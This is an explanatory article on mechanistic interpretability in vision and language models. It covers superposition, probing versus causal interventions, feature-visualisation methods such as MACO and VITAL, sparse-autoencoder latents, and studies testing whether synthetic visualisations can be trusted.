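# Feature visualisation and causal analysis in large vision and language models

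## What a feature is and what the methods can show

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by a training procedure. The people who build a network choose its overall shape and its training data, but they don't choose what the individual weights compute, and usually they don't know. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to find out by examining the numbers a trained network computes between input and output. Feature visualisation, one family of methods in this field, uses pictures or sets of examples to show what an internal part of a network responds to. Causal analysis, another family, changes an internal part while the network is running and measures the effect on the output.

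Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that we already have all the low-level causal facts about a network, since anyone with the weights can redo every multiplication. Researchers can also measure and change any part of it exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or a brain. But billions of multiplications don't help a person understand the network. Researchers therefore have to find larger parts of the computation that people can interpret, then check that the interpretations are correct and not just plausible.

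### From an input to activations

A vision network receives an image as a grid of numbers giving the brightness and colour of each pixel. It passes these numbers through a series of layers, each made up of many neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the layer before by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is called the neuron's activation. It equals ReLU(w·x + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, w is the list of weights, b is the bias, and ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). With weights 2 and −1, a bias of −1 and inputs 3 and 4, the total is 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, so the neuron outputs 1. If the second input is 6 instead, the total is −1 and the neuron outputs 0.

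Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied an image classifier of this kind called InceptionV1. Neurons in its early layers respond to edges and curves. Neurons in deeper layers respond to wheels, floppy ears and whole dog heads, and the network detects a dog head by combining its responses to eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Networks like InceptionV1 apply the same weights at every position in the image, so each neuron has a copy at every position, and these copies form a channel. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) note in *Don't trust your eyes* that researchers use "unit" for both a single neuron and a channel.

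Most language models are transformers, which have a different layout. Most later work relies on the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding table turns each token into a list of numbers. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps for each token position and updates from block to block. Each block has an attention layer, which copies information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately using neurons much like those of a vision network. Both read the residual stream and add their results to it. After the last block, an "unembedding" step converts the vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

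Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the residual stream at any depth is therefore a plain sum:

residual stream = embedding + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

This matters for causal work because a researcher can remove or replace one term in the sum and run the rest of the model as before. The stream also has far fewer numbers than the model has neurons. It has a few hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons. Halfway through a fifty-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have added to the stream as it has numbers.

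Vision transformers use the same layout, with small square patches of an image in place of words. Many add an extra token, called CLS, which the network uses to produce its final classification.

### Directions and features

A list of a thousand activations is also a vector, or a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed set of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products gives the dot product, which measures how far the activation vector points along that direction. A neuron is the simplest case, a direction that gives weight 1 to one activation and 0 to all the others.

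In layers with a ReLU, single neurons are natural directions to look at, because the ReLU acts on each number separately and this encourages meaningful features to line up with single neurons. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate every set of weights that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. So there is no particular reason why the 412th number in the stream should mean anything, and researchers have to find the meaningful directions by some other method.

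A direction is meaningful if it carries a feature, but the field has no settled definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three. The first was any function of the input, but this would count "cat plus car" as much as "cat". The second was any property that people can understand, but a protein-folding network could well represent chemistry that nobody understands yet. They tentatively settled on the third, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model behaves with respect to it. This standard is demanding because researchers must intervene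 on the model before they can call anything a feature.

These definitions also differ on what kind of thing a feature is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes two uses of the word, for a component inside the model and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. It is clearest to use "feature" for the property, as the network represents it, and "neuron" or "direction" for the component that carries it.

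According to the linear representation hypothesis, directions carry features, and an activation vector is roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where starting with the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Counterexamples include features that spread over several interacting dimensions, and Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. That seems right, although most of the tools assume the hypothesis is true.

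### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated features, which makes a network harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images synthesised for it show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny bonnets as separate things, so it isn't responding to some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons also make connections hard to read. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for twenty-five possible relationships.

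The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, on which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A plane is enough to show how this could work. Take three features, A, B and C, and give each a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores an input by adding up the directions of the features present, and recovers each feature by taking the dot product with its direction and applying a ReLU.

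| Features present, each at strength 1 | Stored point | Readouts for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, the other two readouts are −0.5. This is interference, a false signal caused by the overlapping directions. The ReLU removes it completely because it is negative, so two numbers can store three features without error as long as only one is present. With A and B together, the scheme still identifies the right features but halves their strength, and with all three present it loses everything. The first of the two stored numbers is also a small example of polysemanticity, since it changes whenever any of the three features appears.

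So the trick works only if features rarely occur together. Suppose each of the three is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others. Then, of the inputs that contain at least one feature, about 5% contain more than one. If each is present on half of inputs, that figure is 57%, and the storage is close to useless. Real features do seem to be rare, as most patches of most photographs contain no dog's head.

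Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn such arrangements in training. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them, using the same readout with an added bias, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions. When features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their interference is positive, about 0.31 for directions of length 1, and the ReLU can remove it only if a negative bias first pushes it below zero. A space of n dimensions can hold only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially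 with n.

None of this proves that large models work the same way. Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis for language models, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons formed even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Researchers also dispute how polysemantic neurons are. But the hypothesis has shaped the tools, most of all the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

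### Response, information and use

A researcher studying a neuron or a direction can ask what makes it respond, what information it carries, and whether the network uses it. People often confuse these questions, and this causes much of the trouble with interpretability results.

A thermometer and a thermostat on the same wall both respond to the room's temperature, and you can read the temperature from either. Someone who only watched them could not tell which one controls the heating, no matter how long they watched. They could find out by warming each one by hand, because the boiler shuts off only when the thermostat is warmed.

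Observing a model can show that a unit's activation correlates with something in the input or the output. Probes, the standard tool for measuring what information a unit or layer carries, also give correlational evidence. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from the activations. Causal evidence that the model uses an activation comes from an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activation, leaves everything else alone and watches the output. Olah and colleagues rightly say that feature visualisation establishes a causal link, because everything in the synthesised picture is there to make the neuron fire more. But that link is from the picture to the neuron, and a neuron could respond to the picture without affecting the output.

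*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a chatbot refusing a harmful request. If a probe on some layer predicts refusals, refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer might encode something else that drives both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal on the prompts the researcher tried. That is a stronger result, but it doesn't show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold up against a new jailbreak.

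Probing alone can lead researchers to the wrong layers, because a model doesn't always use the information a probe can read. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a twelve-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. They probed its tokens for the count and also used activation patching, which copies tokens from a run on one image into a run on another. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the tokens on the shapes with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens had no effect. In the middle layers, a probe could read much less about the count from the same tokens, yet copying one from a two-object image onto the matching object in a one-object image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2.

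That network is small and its images are artificial, but language models show the same thing. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines cases where a model gave a wrong answer. A probe on the final-layer residual stream still identified the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times the chance rate. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies models that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth from the models' activations, but removing the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect on behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) concerns a probe that tells true statements from false ones, and compares ways of choosing which sparse-autoencoder features to remove. Removing features chosen partly by how they activate flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three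 times as often as removing those best aligned with the probe.

### Origins and order of work

Feature visualisation and causal analysis each have a fairly clear starting point. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. This method searches for an input that makes a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. They were dissatisfied with collecting a unit's top-activating examples because someone still has to guess what the examples have in common. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought causal mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. The method comes from fields such as medicine, where a drug may affect a patient both directly and through the aspirin taken for its side effects. In their example, GPT-2 continued "The nurse said that" with "he"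 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%. Changing "nurse" to "man" changed these figures to 31.5% and 2.4%. To find one neuron's share of the shift, they kept the word "nurse" and set that neuron to the value it takes for "man".

Current work combines the two. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps, in which researchers break the network into parts, describe what the parts do, and test the descriptions. In practice, a researcher chooses a unit, sees what activates it, writes a description, intervenes on the unit, and checks whether the result fits the description better than it fits the alternatives. Choosing a unit is hard because, according to the paper, neurons, attention heads and whole layers all make poor natural units.

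Checking one description can take many tests, as it did for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues synthesised images for these neurons, collected the photographs that activated them most, and drew artificial curves at many angles. When they rotated photographs, one neuron stopped firing as the neuron for the next angle started. They then examined the weights into and out of the neurons, and found that later neurons for circles and spirals used the curve detectors as expected. Finally, they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand and got something that behaved much like the original. Even so, they acknowledged that some rare other stimulus might also activate these neurons. Several of these checks are already laborious for a dog-head neuron. When a check fails, either the description was wrong or the unit was a bad choice, and the researcher has to change one of them.

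## Making images that show what a vision feature responds to

The quickest way to learn what a unit in a vision network responds to is to look at its top-activating examples. A researcher runs the network on a large set of photographs, records the unit's activation on each, and looks at the ten or twenty photographs with the highest values. In a vision transformer, it also helps to mark the patch where the activation peaks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes 6,600 hand-labelled features. Those in the early layers look meaningless from whole images but make sense once the patch is marked.

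When things always occur together, photographs can't show which of them a unit responds to. If the photographs that activate a unit most all show dogs on grass, the unit might respond to the dogs, the grass or both. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) show two latents (single units of a sparse autoencoder) that activate on nearly the same images, in nearly the same places. One represents whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. To measure how much top-activating images reveal, they showed a language model these images for each of 1,000 latents and asked which of two new, similar images would activate the latent more. On bird photographs, the model was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding images that barely activated the latent raised this to 73.0%, so those images are worth looking at too.

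Activation maximisation avoids the problem by building an image from scratch. Nothing puts grass into the image unless grass raises the activation.

### Climbing the gradient

The aim is to find the image x* = argmax a(x), where a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit on image x and the network's weights stay fixed. The procedure has five steps:

1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run the network on it and record a(x).
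3. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient ∂a/∂x, which gives, for each pixel, how much a small increase would raise the activation.
4. Move every pixel a little in that direction: x ← x + η ∂a/∂x, where η is the step size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few hundred or a few thousand times.

A unit with two inputs, weights 3 and 4, and no ReLU has the activation a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Doubling the input doubles the activation, so there is no maximum unless we limit x, for example to a length of at most 1. The activation equals the length of the weight vector, which is 5, times the length of x, times the cosine of the angle between them. It is therefore largest when x has length 1 and points the same way as the weights, which gives x = (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 1.8 + 3.2 = 5.

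Gradient ascent finds the same answer. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Starting from (1, 0), where the activation is 3, a step of size 0.1 leads to (1.3, 0.4). Shrinking that back to length 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29), with an activation of 4.04. The next step reaches 4.56, and further steps approach 5. For a linear unit, the best image is its weight vector scaled to length 1. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, and the search can stop at different local maxima depending on the starting noise, producing different images.

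On a real network, this procedure usually produces an image full of fine noise that activates the unit strongly but in which people can't recognise anything. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) relates these images to adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a network through changes people can barely see. The noise comes partly from the gradient. Many networks slide a filter across the image two pixels at a time. If the filter is three pixels wide, every second pixel in a row falls under two filter positions and its neighbours under only one, so the gradient tends to be larger at the pixels covered twice. Gradient ascent then adds the resulting checkerboard pattern to the image.

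### Constraints that make the image readable

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty and maximise a(x) − λR(x), where R is large for unnatural images and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared pixel values, and it stops those values from growing without limit. In the two-input example, an L2 penalty with λ = 2.5 gives (0.6, 0.8) again with no separate limit on length. It does little to reduce noise, because a row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has the same L2 penalty as 0, 0, 1, 1. The total-variation penalty adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, which come to 3 for the first row and 1 for the second. It therefore suppresses noise, but it also suppresses real edges, since they are differences between neighbouring pixels too.

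Random transformations also reduce the noise. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates and rescales the image by small random amounts, so the search has to raise the average activation over many versions of the image. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect after a small shift, while a dog's ear remains recognisable. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps.

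Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also ran gradient ascent on the waves that make up an image instead of on its pixels. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of these waves, from broad changes of brightness to fine ripples. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. Photographs have most of their energy in the broad waves, so the researchers rescaled the waves to give all frequencies equal energy, and made a similar correction for colours. The same images are still maxima, but the rescaling changes which one the search reaches. The researchers couldn't tell whether the method did more than speed up the search, although it seemed to reduce the noise even with every other constraint turned off.

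Learned image generators restrict the search much more tightly. In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues took a network G, trained to produce realistic images, and searched for the input z that maximised a(G(z)). *DEXTER* (2025) applies the same idea to Stable Diffusion, searching for a text prompt whose image activates the chosen neuron. The results look like photographs, but it's hard to know what came from the generator and what from the network under study. If a unit responds only to stripes, and the generator has learned to associate stripes with zebras, the result may well be a zebra, which is the same problem as with dogs on grass. Tighter constraints make the method more like searching through photographs, so they also bring back more of the misleading correlations that photographs contain.

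### Why older recipes fail on newer networks

The Fourier recipe works on older convolutional networks such as VGG but not on deeper or more modern ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues used it on a vision transformer to make images for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. On average, these images had far more energy in the fine waves than photographs do, while images made with VGG did not. They suspect that in a very deep network, boosting the broad waves isn't enough to stop the fine ones from eventually appearing. Adding more random transformations didn't help.

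MACO fixes the magnitude of every wave that makes up the image at its average over real photographs, and uses gradient ascent to change only the phases. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so the search can still produce a wide range of objects. Fixing the magnitudes also halves the number of values to search over. The method needs only two transformations, added noise and random crops.

On the vision transformer, MACO's images for a class were closer to real photographs of that class than the Fourier recipe's were, with a distance of 1,097 against 1,817 in the activations of the network's intermediate layers. Six other classifiers recognised between 48% and 84% of MACO's images, against 25% to 62% of the Fourier images. MACO improved the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, only slightly, from 258 to 242. When Fel and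 colleagues removed the crops and the noise on a related transformer, the score for the target class rose from about 5 to 11.7 but the images became less realistic, so the most natural-looking image isn't the one that the network responds to most. They concede that a network may rely on something that can't appear in an image with natural magnitudes, and MACO's images would then not show it.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real images instead of maximising an activation. It uses about 50 reference images and searches for a new image whose activations have the same distribution as theirs in each channel of several layers. Suppose a channel for wheels has activations 5, 1, 4 and 6 at four positions in the generated image, while the sorted values in the references average 0, 0, 1 and 6. The method matches values by rank, largest with largest and so on,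 so the targets for the four positions are 1, 0, 0 and 6. The loss is the mean squared difference, (16 + 1 + 16 + 0) / 4 = 8.25, and reducing it removes the surplus wheels. This is why VITAL's images mostly lack the repeated motifs common in other methods' images.

The table gives their results for ResNet50, a common convolutional network. CLIP is a separate model that matches images with text. DeepInversion is an older method that also uses statistics of real activations, but it works only for whole classes.

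| Method | Recognised by ResNet50 itself | Recognised by CLIP | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |

VITAL also outperforms MACO by a wide margin on vision transformers. On ViT-L-32, CLIP recognises 56% of VITAL's images and 18% of MACO's. VITAL is slower, taking about 40 seconds per class image compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO.

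These comparisons somewhat favour VITAL. It starts from photographs of the right class, while MACO uses only average magnitudes over all photographs, so VITAL's images should look more like the class. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to the reference set, CLIP's recognition rate fell to 47%. The MACO figures in the two papers are also hard to reconcile. Fel and colleagues reported that other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of MACO's images for a ResNet, but in Görgün and colleagues' tests, ResNet50 recognised only 29% of the MACO images made for its own classes. The papers used different versions of the network, image sizes and optimisers, so the settings may matter about as much as the method.

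For neurons inside the network, VITAL uses the patches of photographs that activate the neuron most as its references. These patches could bring the grass back in, so VITAL weights each activation by its relevance, a score found by passing the neuron's activation backwards and dividing it among the earlier activations that contributed to it. Görgün and colleagues compared the generated images with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. A VITAL image activated the neuron more strongly than one of these photographs about 56% of the time. A MACO image did so 26% of the time, which is poor for a method designed to maximise activation.

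### Vision transformers and sparse-autoencoder latents

Activation maximisation works on any unit whose activation has a gradient. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies it to a vision transformer by choosing one position in each token's vector and combining the values at that position across all tokens, much as one would for a channel in a convolutional network. The paper's class images for a transformer were more diffuse than those for three convolutional networks and had no clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to attention, which mixes information from the whole image. Inside the network, a single position is also a doubtful target because the residual stream has no privileged basis.

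A sparse-autoencoder latent is often a better target. Its activation is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, usually followed by a ReLU or similar function, so a researcher can add this step to the end of the network and run the same search. Flovik (2025) did this in *SALVE* on a small classifier, using L2 and total-variation penalties and random transformations. For one latent, the image changed from noise to circular shapes and then to the dimpled surface of a golf ball. A ReLU has zero gradient when the latent is inactive, which is most of the time, so a search that starts from noise may make no progress. A researcher can avoid this by maximising the value before the ReLU or by starting from an image that already activates the latent.

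Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, compared latents with ordinary channels in one layer of Stable Diffusion, which generates images by removing noise over many steps. They searched over the model's compressed form of images because working through to the pixels was about ten times slower. One channel produced a mixture of fur, eyes, paws and feathers, while latents produced human figures, roses and cables. The most interesting latent produced coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right. Its top-activating examples shared no object or texture, but they were all composed along the same diagonal, which a person looking through them would probably have missed.

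Channels and latents needed different settings. Channels did better with a total-variation penalty and a smoothed gradient. Smoothing spoiled the images for latents, which did better with a penalty that kept the mean and spread of the compressed image near their usual values. Both needed a good starting image, and every run Szokalski and Modrzejewski tried without one ended in noise. They made this image by strengthening the unit while the model generated a picture. They judged all these results by eye, on one layer of one model.

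### Where a latent fires and what makes it fire

Researchers often name a latent after whatever is in the patch where it fires most strongly. In a transformer, this name can be wrong because attention has copied information between patches by the later layers. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP latent they call "Despair". On one image, it fires most strongly on a patch of bare floor. A heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the image causes it to fire, but only when there is also a frowning face.

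Their method, CaFE, finds the responsible patches by input attribution. It starts with the latent's activation at the patch where it peaks and works backwards through the autoencoder and the transformer, dividing the activation at each step among the inputs that contributed to it, until every image patch has a score. To check the scores, Han and colleagues started from a blank image, inserted the original patches one at a time from the highest score down, and recorded how quickly the latent's activation recovered. At every layer they report, it recovered faster than when they inserted patches in order of the latent's own activation at each patch. The gain was modest for latents that activate at the same patches that cause their activation.

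They also checked the first 100 latents in each layer by hand. Mismatches were rare before layer 9 and rose to about 14% at layer 22. So the peak patch is usually a fair guide, but in late layers it is wrong often enough to justify the extra pass through the network that attribution needs. The insertion test also has a weakness, since a mostly blank image is unlike anything in the training data and a latent could behave differently on it.

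Attribution shows which patch matters, but not which of its properties. To find the property, Gu and colleagues change the latent and turn the altered activations back into an image with a separate decoder. If a latent has activation z on a patch and direction w, they add (γ − 1)zw to the patch's activations, so that γ = 0 removes the latent's contribution and γ = 2 doubles it. One latent's examples suggested that it responded to pale tail feathers, the pose of the tail or birds in flight. Increasing it turned the tail white and changed little else about the bird.

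The measured benefit is small. Adding these reconstructions to the top and bottom examples raised the language model's accuracy on birds from 73.0% to 74.8%, but lowered it on ImageNet from 76.9% to 76.2%. For latents on single patches, the intervention moved the latent in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The decoder is a learned image generator, so it may add details that don't come from the latent.

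### Setting up a run and spotting a bad one

Early layers are the easiest to start with because their features are simple and the gradient passes through few layers, so even a crude search gives clean edges and textures. Middle layers are the hardest to interpret. The people who labelled the 6,600 transformer features found features there for things such as vanishing points and the narrow gap between two objects. Random shifts of the image can also make a transformer's early features harder to visualise. For example, one latent in that collection responds to an L-shaped corner only when the corner lines up with the patch grid, and shifting the image would disrupt that alignment.

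The objective can be the activation of a neuron at one position, which gives a small patch of image, or of a whole channel, which tends to fill the frame. For an output class, it is better to maximise the logit than the probability, because the probability also rises when other classes' logits fall. If two classes both have logits of 0, each has a probability of 50%. Raising the target's logit to 1 takes its probability to 73%, but so does lowering the other logit to −1, and lowering the other logit may produce an image with nothing that resembles the target. The objective can also combine several neurons, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to maximise the summed activations of all the neurons that contributed to a prediction. A sum can be large because one neuron is very active, so each neuron's activation needs checking afterwards.

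A single image can mislead about what a neuron responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a neuron whose image showed the top of a dog's head, with eyes. They then made several images together, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of these showed fur but no eyes. The photographs that strongly activated the neuron were consistent with a response to fur, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The extra term can also add irrelevant details, such as eyes, to an image. Four or five images from different starting noise, plus a few with the extra term, are a reasonable minimum. For a polysemantic neuron, Görgün and colleagues cluster the image patches that activate it most and make one image per cluster. This separated one ResNet50 channel's response to burritos from its response to dogs.

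Fine noise and checkerboards are the most obvious signs of failure. Glaring colours suggest that values are outside the range the network normally handles. If the image changes completely with the starting noise, the search probably hasn't found anything stable. It is easier to miss a shape that comes from the starting noise instead of the channel. Szokalski and Modrzejewski saw what looked like a house in one channel's image, then found the same house in the images for unrelated channels that had started from the same noise. A final image that still resembles its starting picture is suspect for the same reason.

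It also helps to compare the activation on the final image with the unit's range on real photographs. If the activation is lower than on the best photographs, the search has failed. If it is far higher, the image may be adversarial, as with the channel for fur and paws, which reached 14.3 when its normal range was 3 to 5. But the diagonal latent also reached 10.6 against a normal maximum of 3 to 4, and its images were clear and consistent, so a high value is only a reason to check the image more closely. A muddy image doesn't prove that the unit is meaningless, either. One latent in the same study produced a texture like a blurred crowd, but with stronger random transformations it produced cables, which also appeared in its top-activating examples.

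## Testing whether the images can be trusted

A visualisation can be clear, activate its unit strongly and look the same from every starting point, yet still be a poor guide to how the network handles photographs. Geirhos and colleagues have made the most serious case against trusting these images. They showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead, with little loss of accuracy (from 69.1% to 68.7% in one test). Their findings on an ordinary network matter more, because few people have a reason to make such alterations.

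### Comparing visualisations with photographs, layer by layer

If an image made to activate the "cat" unit shows which features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1. They used units in the final layer because each one stands for a known class, so they knew what its visualisation should show.

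For each layer, they compared the activations from two images using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the activations within each image and measures how well the two rankings agree. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class (call the average correlation s), pairs from different classes (d), and pairs made up of a photograph and a visualisation of its class (v). Then they rescaled the result:

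normalised similarity = (v − d) / (s − d)

The normalised similarity is 1 if the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of something else do. For example, if s = 0.30, d = 0.20 and v = 0.21, the normalised similarity is 0.1.

Normalised similarity was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was. This isn't a problem in the earliest layers, since a visualisation can have odd colours and textures and still show a cat. But the middle layers respond to parts of objects, so a good visualisation should have something in common with real cats there. Similarity rose in the last third of the network, but this is weak evidence that the images can be trusted. The search was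 maximising a unit at the very end of the network, and could have activated it without the earlier layers processing the image as they would a photograph.

Unfamiliar content alone doesn't explain why visualisations fail this test. Geirhos and colleagues repeated it with two other collections of photographs, one of which contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, same-class photographs from these collections still resembled each other far more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs. However, visualisations may be further from the network's training data than any photograph.

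The test covered ten classes in one network and used the Fourier method from 2017. It also compared whole layers, and most units in a layer may have little to do with cats, so a visualisation could activate the few units that matter and still score badly.

Some newer methods stay closer to real photographs. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts gradient ascent from a photograph instead of noise, and reports that the network processes the resulting images along a natural circuit. VITAL, which matches the activations of real images, should also do better on the test than the Fourier recipe. But passing would be weaker evidence for VITAL, because it optimises something close to what the test measures. With any method, passing doesn't prove that an image correctly shows what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to grass and its visualisation shows a realistic cow standing on grass, the image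 will pass but wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows.

### What a maximum leaves out

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any method based on activation maximisation can guarantee. For example, the functions x and x¹⁰, for inputs between 0 and 1, both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a person who sees only the inputs that minimise and maximise each function can't tell them apart. But at x = 0.8, the first function gives 0.8 and the second gives about 0.107, so any single guess for the value there will be wrong by at least 0.34 for one of them.

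The error is larger for more extreme pairs. At x = 0.5, x¹⁰⁰ is practically 0 and the hundredth root of x is 0.993, so any guess is wrong by almost 0.5 or more for one of the two. Someone who knew only that the output lies between 0 and 1 could do as well by always guessing 0.5.

The theorem generalises this example to any rule that predicts a function's values from its best and worst inputs. For any function in one of several broad classes, the same class contains a function with the same best and worst inputs, and the same values there, for which the rule is wrong somewhere by at least half the range. This holds for neural networks in general, functions made of straight pieces, and functions that only rise or only fall. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the guaranteed error is a quarter of the range.

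Feature visualisations can be used to predict a function's output only if the function is constant or a straight-line function of a single input. If a function has a known and sufficiently small limit on how fast it can change, they can be used to tell whether an output is nearer the maximum or the minimum, but not to predict its value.

Feature visualisation can fail even for a linear unit with two inputs. If the unit's weights are 3 and 4 and each input must lie between 0 and 1, the best input is (1, 1), with an activation of 7. A unit with weights 4 and 3 has the same best input and activation, so the visualisation can't distinguish them. Limiting the length of the input, as in the earlier worked example, avoids this because the best input then points the same way as the weights. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such constraints can solve the problem for linear functions, but units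 deep inside a network aren't linear.

The theorem shows that a misleading function always exists, but not how often training produces one, which Geirhos and colleagues leave open. The functions in their proof are simple, so we can't rule out that a network would learn one. Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether simpler units are easier to interpret, using human scores for 84 units in InceptionV1. People did better on units whose gradient changed direction less during the first steps of the search (a correlation of −0.36 between change in direction and score). But the straightness of the whole search path was almost uncorrelated with score (0.02), so this is only weak evidence that simpler units are easier to interpret.

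A common reply is that feature visualisation was always meant for forming hypotheses, which researchers then test in other ways. Geirhos and colleagues recommend this use. I think the reply is reasonable, since a wrong hypothesis wastes only time if someone tests it. The diagonal strokes that Szokalski and Modrzejewski found are a good example of something that was visible in a synthetic image but not apparent from photographs. But top-activating photographs also help researchers form hypotheses, and they are much easier to collect. So the reply justifies making synthetic images only if people learn something from them that they wouldn't learn from photographs.

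### What people learn from synthetic images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared synthetic images with photographs in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel in InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs and close to 50% with no reference images. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. The accuracy gap was wider in a second experiment, with 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs.

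Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did no better, statistically, on channels that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations than on random ones. Photographs have an advantage because the test images are also photographs, but that seems fair when the aim is to understand how the network handles photographs. The bigger problem is that participants could match pictures by their overall look without knowing whether the channel responds to the dogs in them or to the grass, which synthetic images are supposed to help distinguish.

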